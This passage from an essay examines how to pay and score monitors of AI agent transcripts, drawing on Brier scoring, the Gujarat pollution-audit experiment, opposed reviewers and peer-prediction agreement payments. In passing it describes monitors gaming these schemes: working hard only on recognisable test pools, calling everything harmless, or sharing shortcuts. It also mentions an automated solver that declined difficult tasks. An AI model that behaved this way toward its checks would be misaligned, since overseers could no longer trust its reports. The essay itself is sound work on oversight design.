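| Strict monitor, says 90% for every flag and 0% otherwise | 0.0091 | −83% |

The monitor in the last row catches 400 of 500 violations, but it scores much worse than a monitor that never reads the transcripts, because it assigns near-certain probabilities of a violation to 995 harmless transcripts. An employer who judged monitors only by catch rate would rate it as highly as the honest monitor.

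AIxCC shows why the baseline matters for simpler scores too. The contest asked the systems to judge 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of them valid. According to *SoK*, two systems judged ten and nine of the reports correctly, while a system that called every report valid would have got eight right.

The baseline shows when a monitor isn't reading the transcripts, but it doesn't make reading them worthwhile. Honest reading improves the average score by only about 0.0011 per transcript. If reading a transcript costs 10 cents, the employer would have to pay about $89 per full point of improvement to cover that cost.

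Planted cases widen the gap between reading the items and giving a constant answer. In a pool where half the items are violations, always answering 0.5% scores 0.495, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the strict monitor scores 0.088 with honest probabilities. Reading therefore improves the score by about 0.16 per item over the better constant answer, so paying about 62 cents per point covers the 10-cent cost of reading an item.

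The tester must tell the monitor what share of the pool is violations, because the honest probability depends on it. In the balanced pool, 99% of the strict monitor's flags are right, so it flags about 80 violations for each harmless transcript it flags. Ordinary traffic has 199 harmless transcripts for every violation, so the odds that a flag is right fall to 80 to 199, or a 29% probability. A monitor that reported 29% in the balanced pool would look far too cautious.

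A monitor that recognises a test pool could also work hard only on that pool. The company should therefore mix some planted cases into ordinary traffic, even though the reward for reading is smaller when such cases are rare.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on paying auditors for accuracy comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a new audit system, run with the state's environmental regulator.

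Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports the results to the regulator. Under the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

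The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the auditor reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
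- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks.

The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit in the second year, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000, so the bonus didn't make the audits more expensive.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants that were under the old system. The table includes their results for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, which plants had to keep below a legal limit.

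| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks of particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of better auditors joining.

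About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

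Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They do have some evidence about the bonus, because it began a year after the other parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

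As printed, the bonus formula averages the signed differences between audits and back-checks, so errors in opposite directions cancel. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low by the same standardised amount would appear perfectly accurate. Squaring each difference before averaging, as the Brier score does, would prevent this.

3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work in January 2015. The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but warn that these estimates rely on strong assumptions.

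### What carries over to AI audits

Gujarat's auditors reported too few violations because their clients wanted clean reports. An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside auditor creates the same conflict of interest, which assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would directly address.

The evidence is weaker for monitors that flag too much. A flat fee removes any reward for flagging or staying silent, and a bonus for matching back-checks can penalise both missed problems and false flags. But Gujarat's auditors had little reason to exaggerate pollution, so the experiment didn't test whether the scheme restrains people who do.

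Back-checks are easier for transcripts in one respect, because a stored transcript stays the same while a factory's emissions can change between two visits. But the colleges could repeat a standard measurement, and none exists for sabotage. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an agent weakened an experiment deliberately. The company should find out how often its back-checkers agree with one another before it cuts an auditor's pay for disagreeing with them. It should also test the back-checkers with planted cases, since Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over time.

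### Paying opposed reviewers

An employer can assign one reviewer to argue that a flagged item is a violation and another to argue that it is harmless. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator. In the paper's model, the employer can't observe how hard anyone searches and can tie pay only to the final decision. A neutral investigator who has found evidence for one side then has little reason to look for opposing evidence, because it might cancel out what they already found.

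In an invented example, a search for incriminating evidence succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a separate search for innocent explanations. Each search costs $10. If only one succeeds, a judge decides for that side. If both or neither succeed, the case stays open.

A neutral investigator earns a fee only when the judge reaches a decision, which happens 40% of the time after one search and 48% after two. Each search costs the investigator $10, and the second raises the chance of earning the fee by only eight percentage points, so the fee must be at least $125 to make the second search worthwhile. At that fee, the employer pays about $60 on average for $20 of work.

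Two opposed reviewers each earn a fee if their side wins. Searching raises each reviewer's chance of winning from zero to 24%, so a fee of about $42 is enough to motivate the search. The employer pays about $20 in total on average.

The calculation assumes that nobody hides or invents evidence. Opposing reviewers have a clear motive to do both, though each also has a reason to expose the other's tricks. The judge must be able to follow the dispute, and a skilled reviewer may beat a weaker one who is right. Having two people argue every flag would also be too expensive for most monitoring, so this method suits serious cases that one reviewer can't settle.

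### Paying reviewers to agree

When nobody can establish the truth, an employer can pay two reviewers for independently reaching the same verdict. Agreement alone is a bad measure when violations are rare, because reviewers can earn more by calling everything harmless without reading. If 0.5% of transcripts contain a violation, two reviewers who each catch 80% of violations and falsely flag 1% of harmless transcripts will agree on 97.9% of all transcripts, while two who call everything harmless will agree on 100%.

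The employer can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which one reviewer's verdict on a transcript matches the other's verdict on a different, randomly chosen transcript. This version belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction.

| Reviewers' strategy | Agreement on the same transcript | Agreement on different transcripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 97.9% | 97.2% | 0.6 points |
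| Call everything harmless | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag every transcript containing "password" (10% of them) | 100% | 82% | 18 points |

Reviewers who call everything harmless now earn nothing. But the last pair, who search for a single word, earn about 29 times as much as the careful readers. Paying for agreement rewards any shared habit, even one unrelated to misconduct. AI reviewers are especially likely to share habits, so they should come from different developers. The employer also still needs some planted cases to find out what the reviewers are agreeing about.

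### Changing the rewards as results come in

An employer rarely knows the right charge or bonus at the start, so it could begin with an estimate and adjust it after each round of checks. If it wants a threshold of 3.8% and finds that only 0.8% of the least certain flags are real, it should raise the charge. If the monitor then misses more planted violations, the employer should lower the charge.

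Agarwal and colleagues automated a similar process. Their solver tended to decline difficult tasks, which shows that the process can succeed on its own measure and still disappoint the employer. Frequent changes to the terms can also make human monitors hold back, because a vendor who expects stricter terms after a good month has a reason to perform less well.

The table compares these remedies by how much an employer has to know about the truth and where each is most likely to fail.

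| Remedy | Need for ground truth | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for false flags | Verdicts on all flags, or on a random sample with a larger charge | Silences true reports if too high |
| Clawback | Later verdicts on paid findings | Leaves false findings with no penalty beyond the lost fee |
| Refundable deposit | A verdict on every report | Deters honest reporters and tempts projects to keep the money |
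| Fixed false-alarm rate | Known harmless items and known violations | Doesn't work if the monitor's scores are too coarse |
| Fixed review budget | Verdicts on the reviewed items | Ignores everything below the cut-off |
| Brier score | Verdicts on items chosen regardless of the monitor's reports | Makes a monitor that never looks seem excellent when violations are rare |
| Flat fee with back-checks and an accuracy bonus | Independent repeats of a random sample | Back-checkers may collude with auditors or share their mistakes |
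| Opposed reviewers | None in advance, but a judge must be able to weigh the evidence | Reviewers may hide or invent evidence |
| Payment for agreement | None, though planted cases help | Rewards shared shortcuts |
| Rewards adjusted over time | A steady supply of checked or planted cases | Improves the chosen measure without improving the work |
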